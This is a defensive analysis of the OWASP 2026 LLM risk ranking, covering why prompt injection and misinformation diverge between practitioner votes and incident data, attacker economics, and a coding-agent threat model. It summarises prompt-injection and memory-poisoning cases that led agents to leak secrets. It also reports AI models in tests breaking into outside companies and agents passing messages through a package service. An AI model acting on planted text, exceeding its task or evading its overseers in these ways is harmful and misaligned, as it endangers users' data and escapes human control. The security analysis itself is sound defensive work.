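The widest disagreements are about prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners consider prompt injection the greatest security risk for applications built on language models, but it would not make the top ten if the ranking used only recorded incidents. Misinformation, meaning false or unsupported output that people or software act on, ranks low among practitioners but high in the incident record. Both findings come from the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026 (OWASP, 2026), released on August 3. This list is separate from OWASP's ten categories for agents, and the 2026 edition is the first to use incident data.

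### How OWASP built the ranking

Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgment. For 2026, the project's leaders also collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. They built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to sort, project founder Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company. The practitioners' vote counts for three quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one quarter, because the leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

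OWASP calls all of these records incidents, although many come from vulnerability databases. A risk can therefore rank high in OWASP's data because researchers have found many flaws of that kind, even if attackers have shown little interest in them.

The table shows the resulting order, with the 2025 ranks as Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, matches them.

| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank | What it covers |
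|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Private data reaching someone who should not have it |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Damage made possible by too many tools, permissions or unsupervised steps |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Compromised models, data or components from outside |
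| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Tampering with a model or the data it learns from or retrieves |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Uncontrolled use that runs up costs, stops a service or lets someone copy a model |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | False or unsupported output that people or software trust |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Leaks of instructions and tool descriptions that users are not meant to see |
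| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the searchable stores from which a model retrieves text |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Software that uses the model's output without checking it |

The changes in rank since 2025 can't be attributed to the incident data alone, because practitioners also voted again. Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any risk on the list, and Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes that rise to the vote. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) instead calls excessive agency's three-place rise the largest. Improper output handling fell five places while its definition widened. Security engineer Advait Patel told ReversingLabs that it fell because the risks above it had become more urgent.

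The vote and the incident record agreed on sensitive information disclosure and, by most accounts, on excessive agency. In a September press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of Zenity, whose business benefits from the finding, calls excessive agency the risk on which the two agree most clearly. One dissenter, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that limiting an AI system's agency also limits its ability to find and repair its own security flaws. He is objecting to the usual remedy, and excessive permissions could still cause as many incidents as OWASP found.

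### Would averaged ranks put prompt injection first?

Suppose OWASP had ranked the risks once by votes and once by incidents, then averaged the two ranks using its weights. Prompt injection came first in the vote. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would fall outside the top ten by incidents but gives no exact place. Eleventh is the best that description allows:

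0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5

Twelfth place would give prompt injection an average of 3.75. If sensitive information disclosure came second by both measures, it would average 2 and would have taken first place from prompt injection. With those ranks, prompt injection could stay ahead only if the vote had more than 90% of the weight, so OWASP probably didn't average ranks.

Averaging scores could produce the published result, because a score preserves the size of a lead. In this invented example, both measures run from 0 to 100:

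| Risk | Vote (75%) | Incidents (25%) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 5 | 76.25 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 65 | 95 | 72.5 |

With these weights, a risk stays ahead of another as long as its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident data. Prompt injection could therefore stay first with almost no incidents if a large enough majority of practitioners were worried about it.

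A third possibility is that the editors kept prompt injection first by judgment. According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders say the balance between vote and data determines every final rank, which leaves no room for an exception. Invicti says the main reason for the top spot is that good defenses keep injections out of the record. The leaders' account is better evidence of the method, and it fits a ranking by scores in which prompt injection won the vote by a wide margin. The argument about defenses would then explain the low incident count but would not have affected the order. Anyone could check this if the project published the vote totals and incident counts for each risk.

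The gap between vote and record for misinformation also suggests that the comparison involved more than ten ranks. Invicti and Respan both describe that gap as the widest, even though prompt injection dropped at least ten places, from first to eleventh or lower. Two rankings of ten risks can't differ by more than nine places, so OWASP either measured the gap in scores or started with more than ten candidates.

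Respan explains that OWASP considered adding several newer risks but folded them into existing entries. For example, instructions hidden in images or audio went into prompt injection, and insecure code written by AI assistants went into improper output handling. If the incident ranking counted instructions hidden in images separately, its prompt injection category is narrower than OWASP's, and including them would have raised that category's count.

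### Testing the "defense effect"

OWASP attributes the low count to what it calls a defense effect. Infosecurity Magazine quotes its guide as saying, "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database." This is reasonable in principle, since a bank with good locks may report few burglaries and still need the locks.

However, a low count supports this explanation only if separate evidence shows that the defenses stopped attacks. Otherwise any count would confirm the ranking, because even a low one could be credited to defenders holding prompt injection back.

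There is some evidence that defenses work. The attempt on the ambient-code project failed, Microsoft found no customers affected by EchoLeak, and models rarely followed the planted texts in Khodayari and colleagues' tests. But these cases don't show that defenders stop enough attacks to explain why this feared technique has so few recorded incidents.

The explanation also conflicts with other conclusions from the same project. Defenders could keep the count low by making models hard to fool, but Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Defenders could also accept that the model will be fooled and limit the damage, which is the guide's main recommendation. If most companies already did that well, excessive agency should be rare in the incident record, but it is one of the biggest problems in both the record and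 the vote.

OWASP could reply that it means "mature security teams," the guide's own term. But public databases also cover companies without such teams, and an attacker whom one company stops can try a less careful one. Good defenses at some companies would then shift many of the incidents to others, and the databases would still count them.

Companies also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet that risk ranks about as high in the incident record as in the vote. A complete version of OWASP's explanation would have to account for why prevention efforts reduce the incident count for one risk but not the other.

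### Attackers may have cheaper routes

Prompt injection may also be rare in the incident record because few attackers try it. The web scans described earlier support this explanation. They searched for planted text directly, so they could find attempts even when victims' defenses blocked them, and they found very few pages with text meant to steal data. The scans provide little evidence about email or private code repositories.

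The malicious OpenClaw skills are useful evidence because attackers could put either harmful code or harmful instructions in them. Few of the skills Guo and colleagues collected relied on prompt injection, unless the fake installation steps count. Harmful code also worked more reliably than harmful instructions in their tests.

That difference connects the two explanations, since models' resistance to injection may be part of why attackers prefer code. If so, defenses do reduce injections, but attackers still break in by another route. A company that reads the low injection count as a success for its defenses could miss the attacks that replaced the injections.

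### Victims may not notice

After a successful prompt injection, the only evidence investigators have may be the later use of a valid key. In the Cline case, even a public investigation found only that prompt injection was the probable way in.

Undetected injections could explain much of the gap in records of harm. They explain gaps in vulnerability databases less well, because researchers can report a flaw whether or not a victim has noticed an attack. Researchers have also tested prompt injection more than most other attacks on agents, so it should probably rank high in a corpus that draws heavily on vulnerability reports. Its absence from the top ten suggests that the way classifiers sort these reports lowers its ranking.

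### The label may describe the outcome

Prompt injection is a cause, while several of the risks listed alongside it are consequences, so one incident can fit two categories. OWASP's definition of excessive agency covers damaging actions that follow from "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs," in Infosecurity Magazine's wording. An agent that deletes files because of planted text fits both that definition and the one for prompt injection. EchoLeak could similarly count as prompt injection, because an email contains instructions for the assistant, or as sensitive information disclosure, because the assistant leaks files.

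The guide itself treats its ten risks as different kinds of thing. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a blogger's reading of the official document, describes a diagram that arranges them in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and impacts at the center. Excessive agency and improper output handling are among the four amplifiers, which can turn a successful injection from a strange answer into a data leak or a dangerous action. Some risks belong to more than one ring.

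A ranking by incidents depends heavily on which part of the attack a classifier records. Suppose planted text made an agent leak data in 30 incidents and delete files in 10. A classifier that recorded causes would count all 40 as prompt injection, while one that recorded outcomes would count 30 as sensitive information disclosure and 10 as excessive agency. Those two risks, which ranked just below prompt injection, are the most likely to gain from labeling by outcome.

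OWASP's report on agentic security, published in June, avoids this by linking prompt injection to six of its ten agentic categories. If the classifiers for the LLM list also allowed several labels per record, outcome labels would explain less of the gap.

Given this problem, a better argument for keeping prompt injection first is that the vulnerability is fundamental. A security practitioner who writes as rharang calls it "in many ways the fundamental vulnerability" of these applications in *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*. Jason Soroko of Sectigo gave ReversingLabs the familiar technical reason, which is that nothing reliably separates instructions from data. Defenders can plan for injection on that basis without assuming that unseen defenses have stopped many attacks.

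### What evidence would settle it?

The explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | What should be true if it is right | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defenses stop injections | Companies block many serious attempts, and poorly defended companies suffer more successful ones | Counts of attempts and successes from agents with different levels of protection |
| Attackers have cheaper routes | Few attackers try injection even where defenses are weak | Decoy agents with valuable-looking data and little protection |
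| Victims don't notice | Investigators find planted text behind thefts they first put down to other causes | Full agent logs from unexplained leaks and stolen keys |
| Labels describe outcomes | Many records filed under other risks began with an injection | A second sorting of OWASP's records that notes both cause and outcome |

Sorting the records again would be the easiest of these tests, because the records come from public databases and no company would have to disclose anything new. Reviewers could take a few hundred of the 6,639 records, note how each attack began and what it led to, and see how far prompt injection rises. They should also separate flaws that attackers have exploited from those that only researchers have.

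Logs from companies that run many agents would be more informative but harder to get. Anyone counting blocked injections would need to separate real attempts to steal data from jokes, security tests and site owners' messages to crawlers. Vendors that sell injection filters count the injections they block, but they have an interest in reporting large numbers.

On present evidence, attackers' use of easier methods and the labeling of incidents by outcome explain the gap better than successful defenses do. The public web shows few serious injection attempts, the malicious skills show attackers choosing other methods when injection was also available, and OWASP's definitions allow an injection to be counted as something else. Undetected attacks probably add to the gap, but nobody can say how much. Defenses surely prevent some injections, but the published evidence doesn't support treating the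 low count as a measure of their success, as Invicti does when it writes that "low incident counts mean the defenses are working."

### Misinformation and incidents without an attacker

Misinformation rose because it ranked near the top in the incident data, although practitioners placed it near the bottom. If it came ninth in the vote and second by incidents, an average giving the vote three times as much weight would be 7.25, close to the seventh place it received.

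Invicti gives an example of harm without an attacker. A developer asks an assistant to check a codebase and file reports of anything broken. The model invents a serious flaw, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The danger grows when an agent acts on the false report by itself.

The practitioners may have been judging something different from what the data measure. People who work in security usually think about attackers, especially when they are given a list of "security risks", but a database of AI harm also includes accidents. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, almost half of the records with real harm were failures without an attacker. Misinformation could therefore rank high even if the voters judged attackers correctly.

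Misinformation is also more likely to enter the record because it is easier to see. Users can see a false answer and publish it, but they can seldom do the same with a stolen key. This difference alone could explain some of the gap between misinformation and prompt injection.

The data don't support Mend.io's claim that the most expensive failures in the record have no attacker. OWASP's ranking is based on the number of incidents, and a single theft can cost more than a frequent mistake does in total. Mend.io's narrower claim, that practitioners pay more attention to attackers than to plain errors, is a fair reading of the vote.

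A team writing a threat model can use both results if it lists accidents and attacks separately. For accidents, OWASP's data are a reason to check an agent's conclusions before anything irreversible happens. The same check may stop an attacker who deliberately misleads the agent, as the site that impersonated DeBank tried to do. But the frequency of accidental errors isn't evidence of how often anyone attempts such deception.

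### Does the list for agents have the same gaps?

The 2026 LLM list treats the model as a component of an application. For models that can use tools and keep memory between sessions, OWASP refers readers to its agentic list, which is not weighted by incidents. The table shows the agentic list's ten categories alongside the best-attested cases from the earlier sections. Assigning cases to categories takes some judgment, for the same reasons that OWASP's incident labels are uncertain.

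| Agentic category | Best-attested case | Evidence level |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Instagram takeovers through Meta's assistant | Successful |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The same takeovers | Successful |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The same takeovers | Successful |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | LiteLLM, postmark-mcp and Cline's altered release | Successful |
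| 5. Unexpected code execution | Attacks on exposed Langflow servers | At least attempted |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | Microsoft's test on an email assistant | Demonstrated |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | Researchers' interception of messages between agents | Demonstrated |
| 8. Cascading failures | No confirmed attack among these cases | Described |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | OpenClaw skills with fake prerequisites, where the agent passed them on to its user | At most attempted |
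| 10. Rogue agents | OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Successful, without an attacker |

One attack supports the first three categories, while three separate attacks support the fourth, supply-chain compromise. Ranking the categories by confirmed cases would therefore put supply-chain compromise first. But that ranking would be based on very few cases, and supply-chain attacks are easier to find because package registries record what people publish and download.

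Expert judgment worked well for rogue agents. OWASP included that category in December 2025, seven months before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real companies' systems. A list restricted to confirmed criminal attacks would still omit the category.

The catalog entries with the least support in the incident record are memory poisoning, messages between agents and cascading failures. Public reports seldom include the detailed logs that would reveal them, so the lack of confirmed cases is less reassuring than it would be for poisoned packages.

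## How far can past incidents predict future attacks?

Past incidents are a good guide to attacks that criminals can repeat cheaply, as long as costs and defenses stay roughly the same. Predictions based on them are unreliable for attacks that victims rarely notice, that have only just become affordable, or that can do enormous damage by succeeding once.

### Attacks that never enter the record

Incident records omit attacks that nobody detects or publishes. Krawczyk and colleagues describe the recorded attacks on AI systems as only a subset of the total.

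These gaps would matter little for setting priorities if they affected every kind of attack equally. A defender ranking threats needs only their relative frequency, and a record missing nine tenths of its cases at random still shows which attack is more common. Incident records are therefore a good basis for ranking attacks that leave similar traces.

Counts of past incidents are a poor guide to future attacks when some kinds of attack are more likely to become public than others. Suppose a public record contains 40 thefts of tokens used to publish software packages and four thefts of data through text planted for an AI agent to read (all figures invented). If outsiders learn of one token theft in five but only one planted-text theft in 50, there were 200 of each. Such a gap is plausible because altered packages are easier to find than planted text, but nobody has measured how large it is.

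Medicine has the same problem with side effects. In *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, Loke, Price and Herxheimer (2007) point out that active surveillance finds substantially more side effects than passive methods do. A low count means little unless the reader knows how hard anyone looked. Anthropic's search of its own test logs was a form of active surveillance, and it found intrusions that the victims had missed.

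### What an absence of reports can show

Some threats to agents have no confirmed attacks. The rule of three is a standard statistical way to interpret a count of zero. If an event never occurs in *n* independent, fully observed cases, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If each deployment of an agent has a probability *p* of compromise, the probability that none of *n* deployments is compromised is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For any higher *p*, it is below 5%.

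Suppose 10,000 companies run a certain kind of agent for a year and nobody reports a compromise. If every compromise would have become public, the 95% upper bound on the yearly compromise rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If victims notice and publish only one compromise in 20, the bound is 20 times higher, or 0.6%. At that rate, 60 of the companies would have lost control of an agent and an average of three cases would become public, but there would still be a 5% chance that none did.

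| Invented assumptions about 10,000 deployments with no reported compromise | Independent, observed cases | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All independent, every compromise published | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| All independent, one compromise in 20 published | 500 | 0.6% |
| 100 groups that each stand or fall together, every compromise published | 100 | 3% |

The last row shows what happens when the independence assumption fails, as it usually does for agents. Thousands of deployments may run on the same model, load the same packages and share the same flaw. If 100 deployments would all fall to the same attack, they provide about as much evidence as one. But shared exposure also helps investigators, because an attack on many companies at once gives many people a chance to notice it. LiteLLM's users, for example, alerted the package registry within an hour and a half.

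The reporting rate of one in 20 is the weakest number in the example, because the bound depends directly on it and nobody knows its real value. *Missing data as data* makes the same point with burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents say they had none, burglary is at least rare, but the same answer from only 10% of them is much weaker evidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators' guidance advises against calculating how common a side effect is from voluntary reports and recommends the rule of three instead. The rule can make a side effect seem more common than it is, because it gives an upper bound and the true rate could be zero.

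Agents also differ from drugs because attackers choose their targets, and a larger sample would not fix this. Ten thousand deployments without a compromise may have good defenses, or they may have had nothing worth stealing that year. The bound applies only to the attackers and conditions of that period.

### When prices change

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) explains why many attacks that would work never become common. Suppose a bank customer uses their dog's name as a password. Anyone who learned the name could open the account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the accounts would yield. An attacker who works on a large scale needs to profit on average, so a method that makes money on one account may still lose money overall.

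Cormac Herley, a Microsoft researcher, argues in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that an attacker's average gain must exceed the average cost, including the cost of failed attempts and of searching for victims worth attacking. If one target in 10,000 is profitable and the attacker needs one success in 20 attempts to break even, the attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. Few such features exist, so attackers never rob most of the people they could.

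The same calculation shows that this kind of safety can disappear quickly. If attempts became ten times cheaper, one success in 200 would be enough, and the feature would have to be only 50 times more common. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues predicted this sort of change in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025). Attackers have traditionally had to choose between a costly effort against one rich target and a generic attack on millions. A language model can study each victim separately at little cost, which makes it possible to tailor attacks to millions of targets. Attackers can also tolerate some errors by the model. If 10% of attempts fail because the model imagined a flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

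Their experiments also showed that the price still mattered in 2025. They searched half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron for passwords and other secrets:

| Method | Passwords found | Share of results that were correct | Cost of processing the emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional scanning tool | Slightly more than 300 | Just below 70% | $1.50 |
| Language model | More than 600 | Over 95% | Roughly $60 to $100 |

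They estimated that the model was worth the extra money if a stolen password sold for more than about 40 cents. They expected falling prices to make using a model worthwhile, since a small model already had higher precision than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price. By September 2026, the card thief Gambit Security investigated was paying only about $25 a target.

People who rely on incident records can reasonably reply that attackers adapt within limits, and that defenders can observe some of those limits, such as what models cost, what stolen data sells for and which tools criminals advertise. Defenders can use this information with Herley's inequality to get some warning of which attacks are about to become profitable. The inequality also gives past frequency a different use, as a sign of what attackers could afford at past prices.

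### An attack that took 20 years, and one that never arrived

Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, existed as research long before it was common. An early attempt, the AIDS Trojan, failed because victims could extract the key from the malicious program. In 1996 the cryptographers Adam Young and Moti Yung presented a design that solved this problem by using one key to lock the files and a different one, which the attacker never gave out, to unlock them. They also proposed that the attacker demand payment in electronic money.

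Few people took the threat seriously. In *Cryptovirology*, Young and Yung recall that some colleagues insisted no victim would ever pay, and that a malware expert dismissed their 2004 book as being of "little practical use". Kaspersky's *The ransomware saga* calls 2007 to 2010 the golden years of blockers, a different kind of ransomware. By 2017, ransomware was an estimated $1 billion-a-year industry, and that May the WannaCry worm locked more than 200,000 computers in over 150 countries. The idea therefore came into widespread use about two decades after it was published.

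Ransomware was technically possible before criminals could make a business of it. Open Forum's *Your money or your digital life* says they still needed communication that was hard to monitor and payments outside financial regulation. The Tor network provided the first in 2004, and cryptocurrencies later provided the second. Herley's article shows how easy it was to miss ransomware's potential. It judged bank passwords the best consumer asset for a thief to target, though still a poor one because banks can reverse fraudulent transfers. It mentioned ransomware in one sentence, as something that works best on people without backups. The economic reasoning was sound, but the conclusion no longer held once criminals had a new way to get paid.

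Researchers regularly publish new ways to use unusual physical signals to get data out of air-gapped computers, which have no connection to the internet. ESET (2021), a security company, compared all 17 sets of malware then known to target isolated networks, some of them built 15 years apart, and found that every one used USB drives. It found no publicly disclosed case of an attacker using the exotic methods, and it urged defenders to block the observed techniques before the theoretical ones.

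The people behind these 17 tools were well-funded spies, so petty criminals aren't the only attackers who prefer easy methods. ESET's evidence is incomplete, though, because security companies discover malware through reports that their products send back, and an isolated computer sends none. Several of the tools had been active for years before anyone exposed them. A spy who used a subtler channel would be even harder to catch, so the safest conclusion is that the exotic methods had not become common by 2021.

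Two cases are too few to show how often research predicts crime, but they suggest asking what is holding an attack back. Ransomware spread once criminals had a way to collect payment. The exotic air-gap methods may remain unused for as long as USB drives, which are easier to use, still work. Prompt injection currently looks more like the air-gap case, because stolen tokens and malicious packages still get attackers what they want. Blocking those routes would give attackers more reason to use prompt injection.

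### When agents change faster than the record

Incident records also become outdated. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that threat models written today might become obsolete as AI systems advance, and recommends that teams keep revising them. In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues wrote that language models were not yet as good as expert humans at finding or exploiting flaws. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, partly through previously unknown flaws. A defender who had set priorities based on incidents from early 2025 would have prepared for a less capable attacker.

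The best reply to this concern comes from Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which argues that AI progress doesn't usually involve large, sudden jumps in ability as long as its inputs grow steadily. If that is right, weaker versions of an attack should appear before the strong one, giving defenders who watch closely some warning. Progress can still accelerate, which would shorten that warning.

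The argument concerns what models can do, but agents also change when their owners allow them to do more. A company that gives its email assistant a payment card creates a new target in an afternoon, without any advance in AI. Even if the assistant has handled email for years without incident, that record provides almost no evidence about what thieves will do with the card.

A lack of past incidents can also make people careless. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within a year. Challenger, a space shuttle, was lost in 1986 after people had grown used to unsafe practices because nothing had gone wrong yet. Willison's worst case is a worm that spreads by prompt injection and adds itself to every package its victims can publish. None of the confirmed attacks on agents described so far fits that description.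 Willison admits that he has predicted a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months and has been wrong each time. Someone who plans from past incidents could fairly ask how many failed predictions it takes before the threat becomes a lower priority, but someone who plans from consequences could answer that shuttle flights before 1986 had also returned safely.

### Frequency or consequence?

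Some attacks would be so damaging that defenders have to prepare for them before the first one happens. GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that ran largely through Claude Code, had no public precedent when Anthropic disclosed it. A threat ranking based only on earlier incidents would have omitted it, and would also omit the first successful use of AI in a catastrophic attack, such as one with a biological weapon.

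*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), which compares the testing of AI systems with older security testing, argues for starting from observed attacks. It criticizes AI red teams for examining only the model, overlooking easier paths to the same end, and speculating about threats without intelligence on real attackers. Jailbreak researchers, for example, often don't check whether the attacker could have found the same content through a web search. The paper proposes building attacker profiles from threat intelligence and system logs, and updating them often. Herley defends a similar priority, arguing that judgments based on past attacks will sometimes be wrong, but that attacks with clear evidence of success must come first because nobody can defend against everything.

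Neither work recommends relying only on incident counts. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends that the profiles also draw on new research. Herley limits the argument to attackers who want money, so it has little bearing on a group that wants to cause mass deaths and doesn't expect a profit.

By contrast, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads regulators to systematically neglect some risks. They point to the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, when calls for more evidence delayed regulation and protected industry. They still call evidence irreplaceable, and want regulators to begin by making companies and researchers look for it. They list 15 regulatory goals for this purpose.

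*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies similar reasoning to models whose weights anyone can download. It observes that ATT&CK and ATLAS describe attackers by what they have done, whereas a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know who might misuse it and what resources they have. The developer has to decide before any incident with that model could occur, and can't recall the weights afterward. Some developers already plan this way. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one whose policy is to model threats in advance whenever it expects a model's abilities to go well beyond existing ones.

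The rule of three shows why an absence of reported attacks can't settle the dispute. In another invented example, a common kind of theft hits 20% of companies a year and costs each victim $50,000, for an expected loss of $10,000 per company. A catastrophic attack would cost $50 million, and nobody has reported one among 10,000 deployments. If every such attack would have become public, the rate could be as high as 0.03%, for an expected loss of $15,000. If only one in 20 would have become public, the expected loss could be as high as $300,000. The true rate may also be zero, in which case money spent defending against the catastrophic attack would be wasted.

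The weakness of this arithmetic is that anyone can move a threat up the list by imagining a larger loss, and no incident record can disprove the estimate. The best protection is to require a step-by-step explanation of how the attack would proceed, so that others can test whether each step is possible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* calls on developers to publish such causal pathways, with sensitive details removed, along with the risks they considered and set aside.

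Google DeepMind describes an "evidence dilemma": waiting for conclusive proof isn't viable when the harm is severe, but precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. It therefore defers addressing some risks until more is known about the abilities they depend on, because defenses are easier to design then.

A precaution against an unproven threat is easier to justify if it also has other benefits. Young and Yung recommended backups against ransomware in 2004, when the attack was still rare, and a company that followed the advice would also have been protected against failed disks and accidental deletion. Shielding a building against exotic air-gap attacks is expensive and does little else, so it requires much stronger evidence of the threat.

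## What would the evidence change in the threat model of a coding agent?

For the coding agent in the earlier example, the record of real attacks would change the order of the threats more than the list itself. Poisoned packages, stolen credentials and excessive permissions would move up. Planted text would stay near the top even though few cases have been confirmed. Memory tampering, model poisoning and collusion between agents would go on a watch list.

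### Two ways to start

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise organizations to base threat models for agents on up-to-date catalogs, such as OWASP's lists and MITRE ATLAS. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* instead recommends starting from profiles of real attackers.

Leath and Huang (2026) show what a catalog produces in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*. They ran their own scanner, which applies MAESTRO's layers to a program's code, on an assistant much like the example. The assistant could run shell commands, read and write files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, the scanner found 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats. One threat was a path from a user's message through the model to the shell, with no check along it.

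For one moderately complex agent, the scanner generated 204 recommended fixes. It ranks fixes by how many of the listed threats each one addresses, which helps a team avoid duplicate work. But the count of threats depends partly on how finely the catalog divides them, and a fix for five threats that no attacker has used would rank above a fix for one common attack.

A team that started from confirmed attacks would have a shorter list of threats, with poisoned packages and stolen tokens at the top. It would probably leave out memory tampering and model poisoning. The team could catch the omission of model poisoning by checking OWASP's 2026 list, which counts third-party models and training data as part of the supply chain, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

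The table draws its coverage from the catalogs and its evidence levels from the incident record. The advice comes from the five governments' guidance unless the table names another source.

| Threat | Entry point | Evidence level | What the attacker needs | Published advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned package | A public package registry | Successful | The ability to publish a package, or a maintainer's stolen token | Allow only approved components and versions |
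| Stolen credentials | The build system, or wherever the company or a supplier keeps a key | Successful | One valid key | Mend.io: short-lived keys with narrow access |
| Exposed service | The test server, or agent software open to the internet | At least attempted | A scan of the internet and a known flaw | Keep components up to date and isolate them |
| Planted text | Bug reports, repository files and web pages | Attempted; success probable in the Cline case | An account that can file a bug report, or a web page | OWASP: assume the model will obey, and limit what it can do |
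| Memory tampering | Text the agent saves for later sessions | Demonstrated | The same as for planted text | Pustozerova and colleagues: record what the agent reads from and writes to memory |
| Collusion between agents | Messages or shared storage | Successful, without an attacker | Nothing, or control of one agent | Verify each agent's identity and log their exchanges |
| Model poisoning | Training data or model files, before the company gets the model | Demonstrated | Access to that data or those files | Verify where third-party components come from |
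| Agent exceeds its task | None from outside | Successful, without an attacker | Nothing | Require human approval for risky steps and keep a way to undo them |

The levels for packages and credentials come from attacks on software companies in general, not on agents in particular.

### What moves up

Poisoned packages come first because a company can install one without being anyone's target. During Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 got into a security company it had not targeted, because the company's scanner automatically installed the package that the model had published. The example agent also installs packages by itself.

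An approved list of packages and versions would block most of this, but the agent would have to stop or ask whenever it needed something new. A company could enforce the list through its own package service, as long as it also treats that service as a possible way out. OpenAI ran such a service so that isolated models could install software, and it reports that its agents left messages for each other there and made the service send internet requests for them. Those agents were unusually capable and ran with reduced safeguards, but an outsider who controlled the example agent could try the same.

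Stolen credentials rank next because they connect several of the most damaging cases. The attackers behind the Trivy and LiteLLM compromises and the altered Cline release all published using a valid token. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which makes login software, told ReversingLabs that an agent's credential should reach only what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. Expiry helps most when a thief waits before using the credential. If malware uses a cloud key within seconds, the damage depends on what the key can access. SC Media reports that OWASP also advises developers not to put keys in the model's hidden instructions, because they should assume that somebody will discover those instructions.

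Permissions move up because they determine how much damage almost every threat in the table can do. They have no row of their own because they aren't a threat in themselves. An agent fixing a bug doesn't normally need the right to delete a production database, and without that right it can't delete one, either by mistake or on an attacker's instructions. The agencies add that an agent should never be able to change its own permissions. Mend.io, which sells tools for finding AI components, points out that a company can't limit the permissions of agents it doesn't know it has.

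The risk of the agent exceeding its task ranks higher for the same reason. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reports that the assistant in the gym-booking case couldn't undo what it had done. The number of known intrusions during tests has also grown. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside organization's system in January 2026. Anthropic missed a batch of records in its first search and found them in August while collecting material for METR.

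### Why planted text stays

Planted text should stay near the top of the ranking, even though it has fewer confirmed victims than exposed servers, because it takes an attacker little effort and researchers have made it work on products very similar to the example.

Researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities analyze eleven attacks on agents in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026). Five of them involve coding agents, including these three:

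| Product | Where the text was | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A code file | Read secret keys and sent them out through a network command that needed no approval |
| Cursor | A ticket in the issue tracker Jira | Leaked secrets from the repository and the developer's computer |
| Devin | A website | Used a tool meant for testing to put all its files on a public server |

The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off approval for individual steps. The company in the example has already done that, and its agent also reads tickets from customers and puts programs on a server. All three cases show that an attacker wouldn't need any ability beyond those in the table, but because they are demonstrations, we can't tell from them how often criminals try this.

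The record affects which defense to choose. The agencies recommend filters that look for malicious instructions, and these may stop crude attempts. But a company that spent most of its budget on filters would be addressing only one rare route of attack. Narrower permissions would limit the damage from that route and from the more common ones.

### The watch list

A team with limited time can list some threats and decide what would make each one urgent, without building separate defenses for them yet. The three threats below belong on that list for different reasons.

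The record described earlier contains no confirmed case of memory tampering, but a successful attack could last a long time. One of the eleven attacks planted a false memory in ChatGPT's Mac app, which then sent all the user's later conversations to an outside server. Since the attacker gets in through planted text, the limits on what the agent may send out already cover much of this threat. The company should still log changes to memory from the start.

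Model poisoning is on the watch list because it is difficult for the attacker, not because the damage would be small. It requires the most access, and if the company rents its model from a large developer, an attacker would have to reach that developer's training data or systems. The threat should rank higher at a company that downloads a model and trains it further, as almost half of the respondents to Grosse and colleagues' survey did.

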